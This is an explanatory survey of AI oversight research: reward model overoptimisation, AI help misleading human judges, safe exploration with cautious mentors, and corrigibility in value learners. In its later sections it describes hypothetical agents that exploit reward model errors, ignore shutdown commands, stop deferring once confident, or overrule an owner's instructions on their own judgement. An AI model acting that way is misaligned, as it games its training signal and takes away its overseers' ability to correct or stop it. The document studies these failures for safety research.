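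Even in ordinary tasks, people can misjudge an action whose benefit comes later. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked people to watch recordings of an agent in a simulated house and mark each moment of progress or error. They pointed out that people may mark a step as an error even though it is necessary for a longer-term goal. An agent trained on such marks may avoid the step.

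### Why the reward model has to keep learning

Even when people judge well, the reward model only imitates them, and an agent that trains against it for long enough will find its mistakes. Leike and colleagues reproduced a clear example of this overoptimisation from earlier work on Atari games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on its scores. The agent's scores from the reward model kept rising while its actual game scores plummeted.

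A simple calculation shows how overoptimisation starts. Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error follow the same bell curve. If an agent writes thousands of answers and submits the one with the highest score, then on average half of that answer's lead in score over a typical answer is error. The answer is still better than most. But if the errors can be much more extreme than the differences in quality, the highest-scoring answer will usually be one that the reward model badly misjudged. Reward models tend to make large errors on answers unlike those they learned from, and training the agent moves it towards such answers.

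One remedy is to use several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same judgements and used only the lowest of their five scores for each answer. They saw no overoptimisation when picking the best of up to 12,500 answers this way, even after they mislabelled a quarter of the judgements to imitate human raters, who typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time. With reinforcement learning, they also needed a light penalty for drifting from the starting model to avoid overoptimisation. The five reward models differed only in their random starting settings and the order of their data, so taking the lowest score protects against errors peculiar to one model. It doesn't help with a mistake in the judgements, which all five would learn.

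The other remedy is to collect new judgements on what the agent does now and retrain. Abramson and colleagues describe a reward model as useful only for behaviour close to the agent's current behaviour. They ran two rounds of retraining with real people, on the task of building towers from objects in the simulated house. People gave an agent building instructions in 55,000 episodes, and annotators marked its progress and errors. The researchers trained a new agent on the resulting reward model, collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent, and repeated the process. Each round produced a better agent, and the second-round agent scored higher than human players. Judging was easy in this experiment because anyone can see whether a tower is standing.

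### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, looked more closely at what makes retraining work. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a method introduced by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model replaces the human judge and its scores are treated as correct. Smaller reward models learn from its choices, and the researchers can measure how far the smaller models' scores differ from the large model's.

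The simulated judge had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions and tools for experiments of this kind. The agent was a language model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models that learned from the judge had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the agent wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the judge chose the better one. A new reward model learned from the choices, and the agent then trained for 6,000 steps on this reward:

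reward = reward model's score − β × log[P(answer | agent) / P(answer | starting model)]

The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty was light (β = 0.0001), so the agent could still drift a long way. The researchers ran four rounds, repeated nearly every version with eight random seeds, and tested the agents on 2,000 instructions kept out of training.

In the first round, the true scores of agents that drifted far enough collapsed to below zero. By the fourth round, agents that had restarted from the original model kept positive true scores even after drifting just as far, and the reward model's scores were much closer to the true ones. Most of the improvement came within three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method the researchers tried, and the average scores reflected only part of it. When the researchers compared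 the whole spread of scores, the reward model and the judge still diverged once an agent had drifted a long way.

The researchers compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which judgements train the reward model? | The latest; a sample from every round; all of them | Using all of them gave the highest true scores |
| Which scores does the agent train on? | The latest reward model's; the average or the lowest from all rounds' models; those of one model with averaged weights | With small reward models, no option clearly beat the latest; with larger ones, the average and the lowest improved a lot |
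| Where does the agent start? | The original model; the previous round's agent; a blend of earlier models | The original model was the most reliable |

The starting point determined whether an agent could recover from an early mistake. Agents that continued from the previous round's agent overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because long training had left their answers with too little variety to improve. Blended agents improved from round to round on average, but the runs that had overoptimised badly didn't recover. Agents that restarted from the original model didn't carry over earlier mistakes, but they also lost any useful skill the previous agent had gained. Abramson and colleagues had used the same method in their tower-building work, keeping all the judgements and restarting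 the agent each time.

In this recipe, the collection of judgements grows with each round. That is safe with a simulated judge, which is right by definition. With people, the collection would also keep every judgement they made when they were misled, including those from early rounds, when their helpers were at their worst.

The simulated judge also differs from a person in applying the same standard to the fourth round's answers as to the first's, however strange the answers have become. A person may find later answers harder to rate because the agent has become more capable or has learned to look good. The judge was about 17 times the size of the agent, but recursive reward modelling is meant for agents that are more capable than their judges. Wolf and colleagues showed that a reward model can largely catch up with a judge over several rounds, but they did not test whether the judge can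 keep up with the agent, or whether an AI helper would make that easier.

### What AI help does to human judges

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they guessed, discussed it with a chatbot and answered again. When asked directly, the chatbot had correctly answered three of each person's four questions.

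People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the chatbot. Talking to the chatbot helped them tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but it usually made them trust its answer more even when it was wrong. On average, a conversation multiplied the odds that people gave to the chatbot's original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

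Half of the participants first read arguments from the chatbot for both possible answers. This gave no reliable benefit overall (73% accuracy against 69%), but it made people more accurate on the questions the chatbot had got wrong. Across both groups, people overcame the chatbot's original error 72 times. In 40 of these cases they drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from its replies, and in 20 the chatbot gave the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions will presumably work less well on models whose errors are consistent.

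The second study gave people more time and better pay. Each of 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question checking them online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written. They got 73% of the questions right, and those without the list got 74%. In both groups, checking online made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right.

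Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Someone who expects an answer to be right may count every supporting detail in its favour, even details that have little to do with whether it is true. Another ten people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 of the others. Ten people is a small group. Experts also thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested points were likely to help, so better help might have produced a better result.

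In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions people were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. Much of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That would still be a real gain, but it would shrink as models learn what the people know.

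*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study at Google DeepMind, had more success by controlling which cases people judged and what they saw. The researchers collected 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini and asked whether each was accurate. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of human raters about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Giving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

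The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences. Only showing raters the checker's search results and the passages it quoted as evidence, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. This raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the checker was right, but made raters less accurate when it was wrong. With the evidence alone and a majority vote among the raters, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

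By a later wave, the raters had more practice, and their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer improved their judgements of the difficult sentences, and adding the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy. Jain and colleagues also mention CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for faults in other models' work. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

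The most recent evidence, from the study of 416 raters described earlier, points the same way. Besides subtasks, Shi and colleagues tested showing raters three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a reason, in random order and without revealing which one Sonnet preferred. Even so, on questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% without help. In one set of conversations that tested judgements about values, Sonnet sometimes preferred a wrong answer but also listed the right one. Raters who chose from the list in those cases picked the right answer only 16% of the time.

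On 12.7% of the questions, people without help were right and Sonnet was wrong, so anyone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78%, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and judges to see whether a program could make that choice. On average, the program's choices scored slightly worse than always using whichever of the two was better overall. People's mistakes overlapped with a model's less than two models' mistakes overlapped with each other, which is a reason to be wary of replacing the person with a second AI judge.

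In all of these studies, researchers had an answer key, so they could tell when help had misled people. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That is too strong if people, like the patient who chose the more reassuring summary, can be wrong about what they would want if they knew more. Even so, when a helper changes someone's judgement on a question of value, there may be no answer key to show whether it informed or misled them. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. Recording their judgements before and after the advice would at least let researchers see how much the help changed them, and look more closely at the cases where they changed most.

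## Learning which actions are safe from a cautious mentor

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are meant to improve a learner's judgement of what people want. A learner that acts in the world must also know what its actions will do, and it usually learns this by trying them. Trial and error works well as long as the learner can recover from every mistake.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of a mistake that can't be undone. An agent has two actions, a and b. Each time it takes action a, it earns a reward of 1. If it ever takes action b, it enters a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does next. Kosoy calls such a state a trap. A second world is the same except that the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by risking the trap, so any way of choosing does badly in at least one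 of the two worlds.

Theorists usually measure a learner by its regret, the gap between the reward it collects and the reward that the best possible policy (rule for choosing actions) would have collected. Most proofs that regret stays small assume that traps don't exist, or that someone regularly returns the agent to its starting point. Other proofs redefine regret by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent in a trap does perfectly well by that standard, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Algorithms that keep exploring at random eventually enter every trap they encounter, as Kosoy points out, so they are acceptable for video games but not for surgery.

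### Safe eventually, or safe throughout

Many guarantees about learning agents are asymptotic, meaning that they describe how the agent behaves in the limit, after unlimited experience. Michael Cohen's forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that nobody can prove the stronger claim that a value-learning agent will be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1, even if the agent knows exactly what counts as evidence about human values. The agent can learn almost any values, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and there is a tiny chance that they will write exactly that sequence into the agent's. This argument doesn't rule out safety in the limit, because over a long enough life the share of flipped bits settles at a very low rate, which a competent learner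 should be able to handle.

Cohen didn't conclude that value learners are dangerous, and said he was willing to accept the risk of very unlucky cosmic rays. His example still shows how little a guarantee about the limit rules out, since an agent that destroys a city in its first week counts as asymptotically safe if it behaves perfectly afterward.

Even a risk that shrinks every day can add up to near-certain disaster. Suppose the chance of irreversible harm on day t is 1/(t + 1), so that it is 1/2 on the first day, 1/3 on the second, and so on. The chance of getting through T days without harm is:

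1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

After 99 days that is 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk on day t is 1/(t + 1)² instead, it also falls towards zero, but the agent has a 50% chance of never causing harm. People need a bound on the total risk from the first day onwards to tell such agents apart.

### Growing a safe set from its edge

Such bounds exist for learners that start with some safe actions and extend the set carefully. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, presented an algorithm called SafeOpt and tried it on spinal cord stimulation for patients recovering from injuries. Doctors can choose among many patterns of electrical stimulation, some of which might cause pain. If the doctors know at least one safe pattern, SafeOpt can start there and look for other safe patterns, since similar patterns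 tend to have similar effects.

SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ as safe if it has already certified some setting x for which

lowest plausible score of x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ h

where h is the lowest acceptable score and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. Suppose that safety needs a score of at least 0, that a setting already tried scores at least 1, and that the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. A setting 0.5 away must then score at least 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so SafeOpt can certify everything within 0.5. It can next test a setting at the edge of that range. If the score there is comfortably above zero, the range grows again:

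| Setting tried | Score | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.35 |

In this example, the score reaches zero at 1.4. If settings between 1.4 and 2 are harmful and the best setting is at 3, SafeOpt approaches 1.4 in smaller and smaller steps but never tries 3, because no measurement it can safely take rules out that 3 is harmful too. A gap with no harmful settings can also stop it if the scores there are so close to zero that measurement error hides the difference. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with the same limited accuracy could certify any setting beyond the gap as safe, so they compare SafeOpt with the best setting it can reach safely.

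Real measurements are noisy, so the rule uses the lowest plausible score. SafeOpt keeps a range of plausible scores for each setting and narrows it with every test. It looks at the certified settings that might be the best or might let it certify new ones, and tests the one whose range is widest. Sui and colleagues proved that with high probability every setting SafeOpt tries is safe, including the first. They also proved that within a finite number of tests it finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can reach.

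The proof depends on somebody knowing L. If the score in the example could really change by 4 per unit of distance, a setting that SafeOpt had certified at 0.5 might score −1. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants of SafeOpt don't use L to determine which settings are safe. There also have to be signs of danger before the harm occurs. Pain may rise gradually with the strength of a current, but a valve setting can look harmless right up to the pressure at which the tank bursts.

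SafeOpt also assumes that one test doesn't affect which tests are possible next. That is false for a drone, which might fly safely into a canyon and be unable to get out. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) extends the method to moving systems by exploring only places that the system can safely reach and return from. It proves that the system can explore essentially all of these places in finite time.

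A doctor who could vouch for only one setting may end up with a learner whose safe action set contains hundreds. The learner has gone beyond its supervisor in learning which settings hurt, but someone else decided how much pain was acceptable.

### An advisor who never enters a trap

For most jobs nobody can supply a number like L, but someone may already do the job without causing disasters. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, in each round the agent either acts or lets an advisor act in its place while it watches.

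Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every situation it has at least a small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. Otherwise the advisor can be quite bad at the job.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. From time to time it picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it delegates to the advisor if any hypothesis still on its list implies that the advisor would never take that action in this situation. An action that the advisor might take can't lead into a trap, since the advisor never takes actions that do.

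In the comments on Cohen's post, a reader asked Kosoy whether this means the AI acts only when it has seen a human take the same action in the same state. Kosoy answered that the AI can generalise. For example, after watching an advisor walk across several dry floors, the AI might become confident that the advisor would walk across any dry floor.

Kosoy's regret bound depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If H is roughly the number of future rounds that matter to it, then for large H:

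average regret per round ≤ constant × H^(−1/4)

number of delegations ≲ constant × H^(1/4)

If the agent plans 10,000 times as far ahead, the bound on its average regret falls to a tenth, while the bound on how often it needs help grows only tenfold. Kosoy offered this in reply to Cohen's question because it applies to finite planning horizons, not only in the limit.

Some risk remains because the agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, and unlucky observations might make it drop the true one. If it never dropped any, a far-fetched hypothesis could keep it delegating to the mentor forever. With ten initially equally likely hypotheses and a threshold of one in a thousand, the chance of ever dropping the true one is at most about 1%.

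The agent can become much better at the job than its advisor. Suppose the advisor chooses at random among 50 safe actions, of which one is best. Once the agent has worked out which one, it can take that action nearly every time. Kosoy's bound compares the agent with the best possible policy rather than with the advisor. But the agent only takes actions it believes the advisor might have taken. It also gets no better at judging what people want, because Kosoy's theorem assumes the agent is given the correct reward for every state.

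The advisor doesn't have to explain why an action is safe, or even know why. But never entering a trap is a lot to ask of a person, and Kosoy later allowed the advisor a small chance of entering one. One reason was that people might want an advanced AI to stop a dangerous one, which the advisor couldn't do alone. An advisor who is too cautious to act against the dangerous AI may lose everything.

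### Assuming the worst

Kosoy's theorem covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) removes most of these limits. Their agent can consider an infinite list of models of the world, including models in which the same situation never occurs twice. It prefers policies that do well even if the world is worse than it seems.

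The agent ranks its models by probability and goes down the list until the models it has counted cover more than a chosen share of its belief, β. It then works out how each policy would do in the worst of these models, and prefers the policy with the best worst case:

chosen policy = the π that maximises [ the minimum, over the models ν it has counted, of V(π, ν) ]

Here V(π, ν) is the reward the agent expects from policy π if model ν is true. Suppose the usual valve setting in a chemical plant is worth 0.6 in every model. A new setting is worth 0.9 in a model with 70% of the agent's belief, 0.8 in one with 20%, and 0 in one with 8%, where the tank bursts. If β is 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models, which together hold 90% of its belief. The new setting is worth at least 0.8 in both, so the agent uses it. If β is 0.95, the agent must also consider the third model, so it keeps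 the usual setting.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor act. To decide when, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

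Cohen and Hutter proved that in the limit the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of its asking for help approaches zero. They couldn't say how long either takes. Their safety result is stronger, since it covers the agent's whole lifetime. Take any event E that has never happened and that is not too complicated for the agent's models to detect. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

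1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to one particular model. This model matches the real world until E happens, and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. No observation can count against it relative to the true model before E has happened. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps including this model in its worst case, and any plan that causes E looks worthless. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is or that it would be bad.

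This protection can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent begins with more confidence in the true model. In general, no computer could do the agent's calculations, and they offer the agent as an ideal for practical designs to approximate.

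The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably let its mentor be the first to cure a disease, for the same reason that it wouldn't be the first to cause an explosion. Cohen and Hutter also show that, as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take.

It can still choose better within that behaviour. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. This resembles Kosoy's agent improving on an advisor who acts safely but carelessly.

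The mentor needs to avoid disasters but doesn't need to recognise them. Cohen and Hutter contrast this with having a person watch an AI system and step in when something looks wrong. That person might not see that a complicated series of actions was leading to a disaster, even though they would never have caused one that way themselves.

### How often the learner has to ask

A learner can safely ask for help less and less often only if it can tell when it needs help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that safely reducing the rate of asking to zero is impossible in general. If the mentor's choices follow a complicated enough pattern, any learner that does so is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one.

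The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the learner find the right action in another, so it has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked the mentor. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up. A learner that makes 10,000 wrong guesses, each with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, has about a 0.005% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

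The outlook is better if the mentor follows a rule that a learner could pick up in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are cheap. Plaut and colleagues also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor would treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray in a certain way, the same treatment should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. Their learner forms a guess about what the mentor would do. If it has received the same advice in a similar enough situation before, it acts on the guess, and otherwise it asks. The total risk it adds to the mentor's own is at most about

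L × largest distance it accepts as similar × number of mistakes

where L now measures how quickly advice becomes less safe as the situation changes. A learner with a longer job to do accepts only smaller distances, which makes each mistake less dangerous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell showed that the total added risk approaches zero as the job gets longer, and so does the share of steps on which the learner asks. Ordinary results about learning bring only the average risk per step down to zero, which would still allow a catastrophe.

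A machine that does nothing useful can easily avoid catastrophe. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could also do its job well when its actions have lasting effects. Their 2025 work showed that it can. Their learner earns nearly as much reward as the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, and it asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps, even if it never sees exactly the same situation twice.

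The share of steps on which the learner asks for help can shrink very slowly. Over T steps, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 3% of them if one feature is enough, but about 53% if ten are needed. The learner also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an unsolved problem.

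Unlike the agents of Kosoy and of Cohen and Hutter, this learner never sees rewards, only what the mentor would do, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will outperform the mentor. Its advantage is that it can work with almost no supervision, which would matter a good deal in a hospital with one expert and a hundred machines. Plaut, Zhu and Russell add that if a dangerous job has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for it.

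A learner that already understands how the world works needs far fewer corrections. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that knows exactly what its actions will do but not how much a person cares about their side effects. A self-driving car might park perfectly and leave the neighbouring cars boxed in. In each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy is much worse than what the person would have done, the person rejects it and shows the agent what to do. The total number of rejections is at most about

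d² × log(d/ε)

where d is the number of unknown quantities in the person's values and ε is the loss the person will tolerate. This limit holds however many tasks follow and whatever they are, because every rejection rules out some of the values the person might have had.

The person must be able to judge every proposal and demonstrate the best alternative. Amin and colleagues say that a worse policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person fails to notice that it's worse. That may be reasonable for parking, but when a policy can cause irreversible harm, the person's failure to notice may be exactly what makes it dangerous.

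### Outgrowing a parent

If the mentor can recognise good results without knowing how to get them, the learner may find better strategies than the mentor's. Frye and Feige (2019) tested this in *PARENTING*, a training method loosely modelled on how people raise children. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent pauses and offers its parent two possible actions. The parent can choose one, accept either or reject both. The agent also records short clips of its behaviour, and the parent later says which of two clips is better. The agent learns directly to do what the parent prefers.

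Frye and Feige first tested the method in a small grid world, where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning fell in about 2,300 times before it learned the best route. One that learned only from the parent's comparisons of clips fell in 47 times. With the most cautious version of the full method, the agent fell in 0.6 times on average but made about 49 requests for guidance.

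By itself, this would make the agent only about as good as its parent. To get further, Frye and Feige added a step called maturation, in which the agent shows the parent longer and longer clips. A parent may not see the point of a strange move by itself, but may approve of it after seeing what it led to. Only the first move in each clip is new, and the agent chooses the rest with skills it has already learned. In chess, a parent who can see only one move ahead wouldn't value a position that offers checkmate in two, so the clip has to continue until the parent can see the advantage.

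To compare two clips that start from the same situation, the parent adds up:

reward earned during the clip + reward the parent could earn from where the clip ends

The parent needs to know how well it could do from the final position, but doesn't need to understand the agent's strategy. Frye and Feige tested this in a garden where the agent watered dry plants. The parent always walked clockwise and managed about two waterings in ten steps. The agent learned to turn back whenever that let it reach a dry plant sooner. After training on clips of up to four steps, it did nearly as well as an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which managed more than five waterings.

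The parent in these experiments was a computer program that calculated the value of each clip exactly. Frye and Feige acknowledge this and limit their claims to settings where people already understand the dangers. The garden also contained a bucket of water, and stepping into it made every plant look green to the agent. The parent never favored this because its calculations took the bucket into account. A human parent who saw only the green plants might have preferred clips of the agent in the bucket, and maturation would then have taught the agent to step into it.

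Frye and Feige's reason for not using a reward model is also relevant to recursive reward modelling. In another grid world, the agent could reach its goal in five steps by pushing a box irreversibly into a corner, or in seven steps by moving it out of the way safely. If a reward model gives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the irreversible push and 0 for everything else, the safe route scores 1 and the harmful one scores 0. If the reward at every step is 1 lower, the safe route scores −6 and the harmful one −5, so an agent trained on those rewards would choose the harmful route. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish these two reward models, because the change lowers both clips' scores by the same amount. Developers have to choose between the models in some other way, and Frye and Feige warn that doing so by trial and error would also be unsafe.

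People can also warn a learner about dangers that neither has encountered. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) trained a system to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions. The system then used these predictions to generate situations, some chosen because they looked dangerous, and asked a user to rate them. In a simple navigation task, it learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the finished agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time.

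The users were simulated, and the system gathered its first data by moving around at random, which would be dangerous in many real places. Reddy and colleagues suggest using recordings of a careful expert instead. Their method also assumes that the user knows which states are unsafe. Someone who doesn't know that mixing two cleaning products produces a poisonous gas may see nothing wrong with an imagined scene in which a robot mixes them.

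## Value learners that correct their own picture of human values

A learner with a cautious mentor asks for help when it can't rule out a disaster, while a Bayesian value learner asks because it isn't sure what people want. It starts with a list of hypotheses about their values, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes what people do and say. It uses Dewey's rule to choose actions and to decide whether a question is worth asking. Such a learner might keep correcting its picture of human values without anyone having to train a successor.

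### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out a box of old papers. This is worth +10 if its owner wants the box gone and −100 if she doesn't. Asking her first costs 1, because it interrupts her, and leaving the box alone is worth 0. If p is the robot's probability that she wants the box gone, its other two options are worth:

throw it out = 10p − 100(1 − p)

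ask, then do as she says = 10p − 1

| Probability that she wants it gone | Throw it out | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −94.5 | −0.5 | Leave it alone |
| 90% | −1 | 8 | Ask |
| 99.9% | 9.89 | 8.99 | Throw it out |

The robot stops asking once it is more than 99% sure, which is sensible if its probabilities are accurate. At 99.9%, it would have to ask 1,000 questions, with a total penalty of 1,000, to prevent one mistake with a penalty of 100.

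Similar reasoning can lead a machine to let people switch it off. If the owner reaches for the switch, she probably dislikes what the machine is about to do, so stopping looks better than carrying on. Researchers have studied this in a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a machine both serve the person's goal but only the person knows what it is. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the argument works for an agent that has well-founded uncertainty about its goal and a correct model of the people it is learning from.

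The same paper cites Milli and colleagues, who found that when a person isn't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on what she really prefers can serve her better than one that follows her instructions literally. If the owner tells the robot to throw out the box because she has forgotten that her mother's letters are in it, a robot that keeps the box has judged her wishes better than she did. But a value learner does better than an obedient machine only when it disobeys, and the owner may not be able to tell whether it disobeyed because it understood her wishes or because it has gone wrong.

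### Fully updated deference

The robot asks fewer questions as it learns, and eventually it may stop deferring to people. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes why this worries some researchers. Designers might hope that an AI system uncertain about its true goal will let them shut it down, because they know something about that goal that it doesn't. But the system may do even better by observing them to learn what they know and then carrying on. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them, their objections no longer give it a reason to stop.

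A value learner can become confident and stop asking even when all its hypotheses are wrong. Suppose a robot considers only two hypotheses, that its owner wants old paper gone and that she wants old paper kept. In fact, she throws out newspapers and keeps letters. Say that her throwing out a newspaper is three times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. If the robot starts with even odds, then after it sees her throw out five newspapers, the odds are 3⁵ = 243 to 1 in favor of the first hypothesis, a probability of 99.6%, and it throws out her letters without asking.

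The robot's arithmetic is correct. Bayesian updating only compares the hypotheses on the list, and one wrong hypothesis can come out far more probable than another. The owner's protests could still bring the odds down here, because one of the two hypotheses predicts that she will protest. They couldn't correct an error that all the hypotheses shared. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Because it isn't quite sure which colour that is, it might ask people about colours for years without ever asking whether they want paperclips.

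Errors of this kind seem hard to avoid. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives examples in which a value learner ignores a shutdown command because its representation of the reward has a plus sign instead of a minus. The paper says that many other errors could have similar effects, and that programmers will probably have to rely on approximations. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) points out that inferring preferences from behaviour requires a model of how the two are related. One common model assumes that people always choose what is best by their own standards. The true relationship is much more complex than any model in use, so all of them are wrong to some degree.

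### Why a rough idea might be enough

Christiano suggested a way around this in *Corrigibility* (2017). An agent that only roughly understands its overseer's wishes can still know that she wants it to understand them better. The robot that is wrong about letters might know that its owner wants it to ask before destroying anything she can't replace.

The agent Christiano had in mind acts on what the overseer wants from it now, including her wish to be able to correct it. When she presses the off button, it turns off because she wants it to, without first working out whether this would serve her long-term values. He contrasted this agent with one that accepts correction only as a means to long-term values it shares with her. That agent can become her adversary if its values differ even slightly from hers. He thought CIRL had the same weakness, because the agent's model of the person will inevitably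 be somewhat wrong.

Christiano's argument depends on some human wishes being much easier to learn than others. He thought an agent could predict that people don't want to be lied to without having a very accurate model of them. He also thought that recognising whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing a deceptive plan, so an agent clever enough to deceive people should also be able to tell that they would object. On this view, more capable agents would be better at such predictions.

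If this is right, there is a basin of attraction around corrigibility, a set of starting points from which a self-correcting process ends up in the same place. Christiano compared the agent to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam. This self-correction was an important reason for his optimism about iterated amplification. The values of a growing group of assistants might drift a little in each round, but a group that stayed corrigible would keep trying to correct the drift.

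He admitted that the argument was informal and that corrigibility learned from examples could fail in unfamiliar situations. The approach has also had little testing. Max Harms has developed a related proposal in which being correctable is the AI's only goal, but in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that essentially no empirical work had followed.

### From one utility function to a better one

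Christiano was describing agents built to be corrigible. In two 2024 forum posts, *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* and *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Roger Dearnaley made the bolder claim that a capable agent whose goals are merely close to its makers' would work out for itself that it ought to learn their values properly.

Dearnaley begins with how made objects get their purpose. A spider makes its web to catch insects, and that purpose is why a web with a hole in it ought to be mended. In the same way, an AI system's purpose is whatever its makers intended, or would have intended if they had made no mistakes. Since people are still new to building such systems, its utility function almost certainly contains errors. Here U is the current function, U′ is a proposed replacement, and U* is the ideal, under which the system would make the decisions its makers would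 make if they knew more and could think better.

Dearnaley's solution is for the agent to decide whether to adopt U′ by treating "U is closer to U*" and "U′ is closer to U*" as rival scientific hypotheses and looking for evidence. Comparing how the two functions score the change wouldn't help, because keeping U will always score higher under U, and switching to U′ will always score higher under U′, whichever function is closer to U*. The agent can't check them against U* directly either, because nobody can compute U*.

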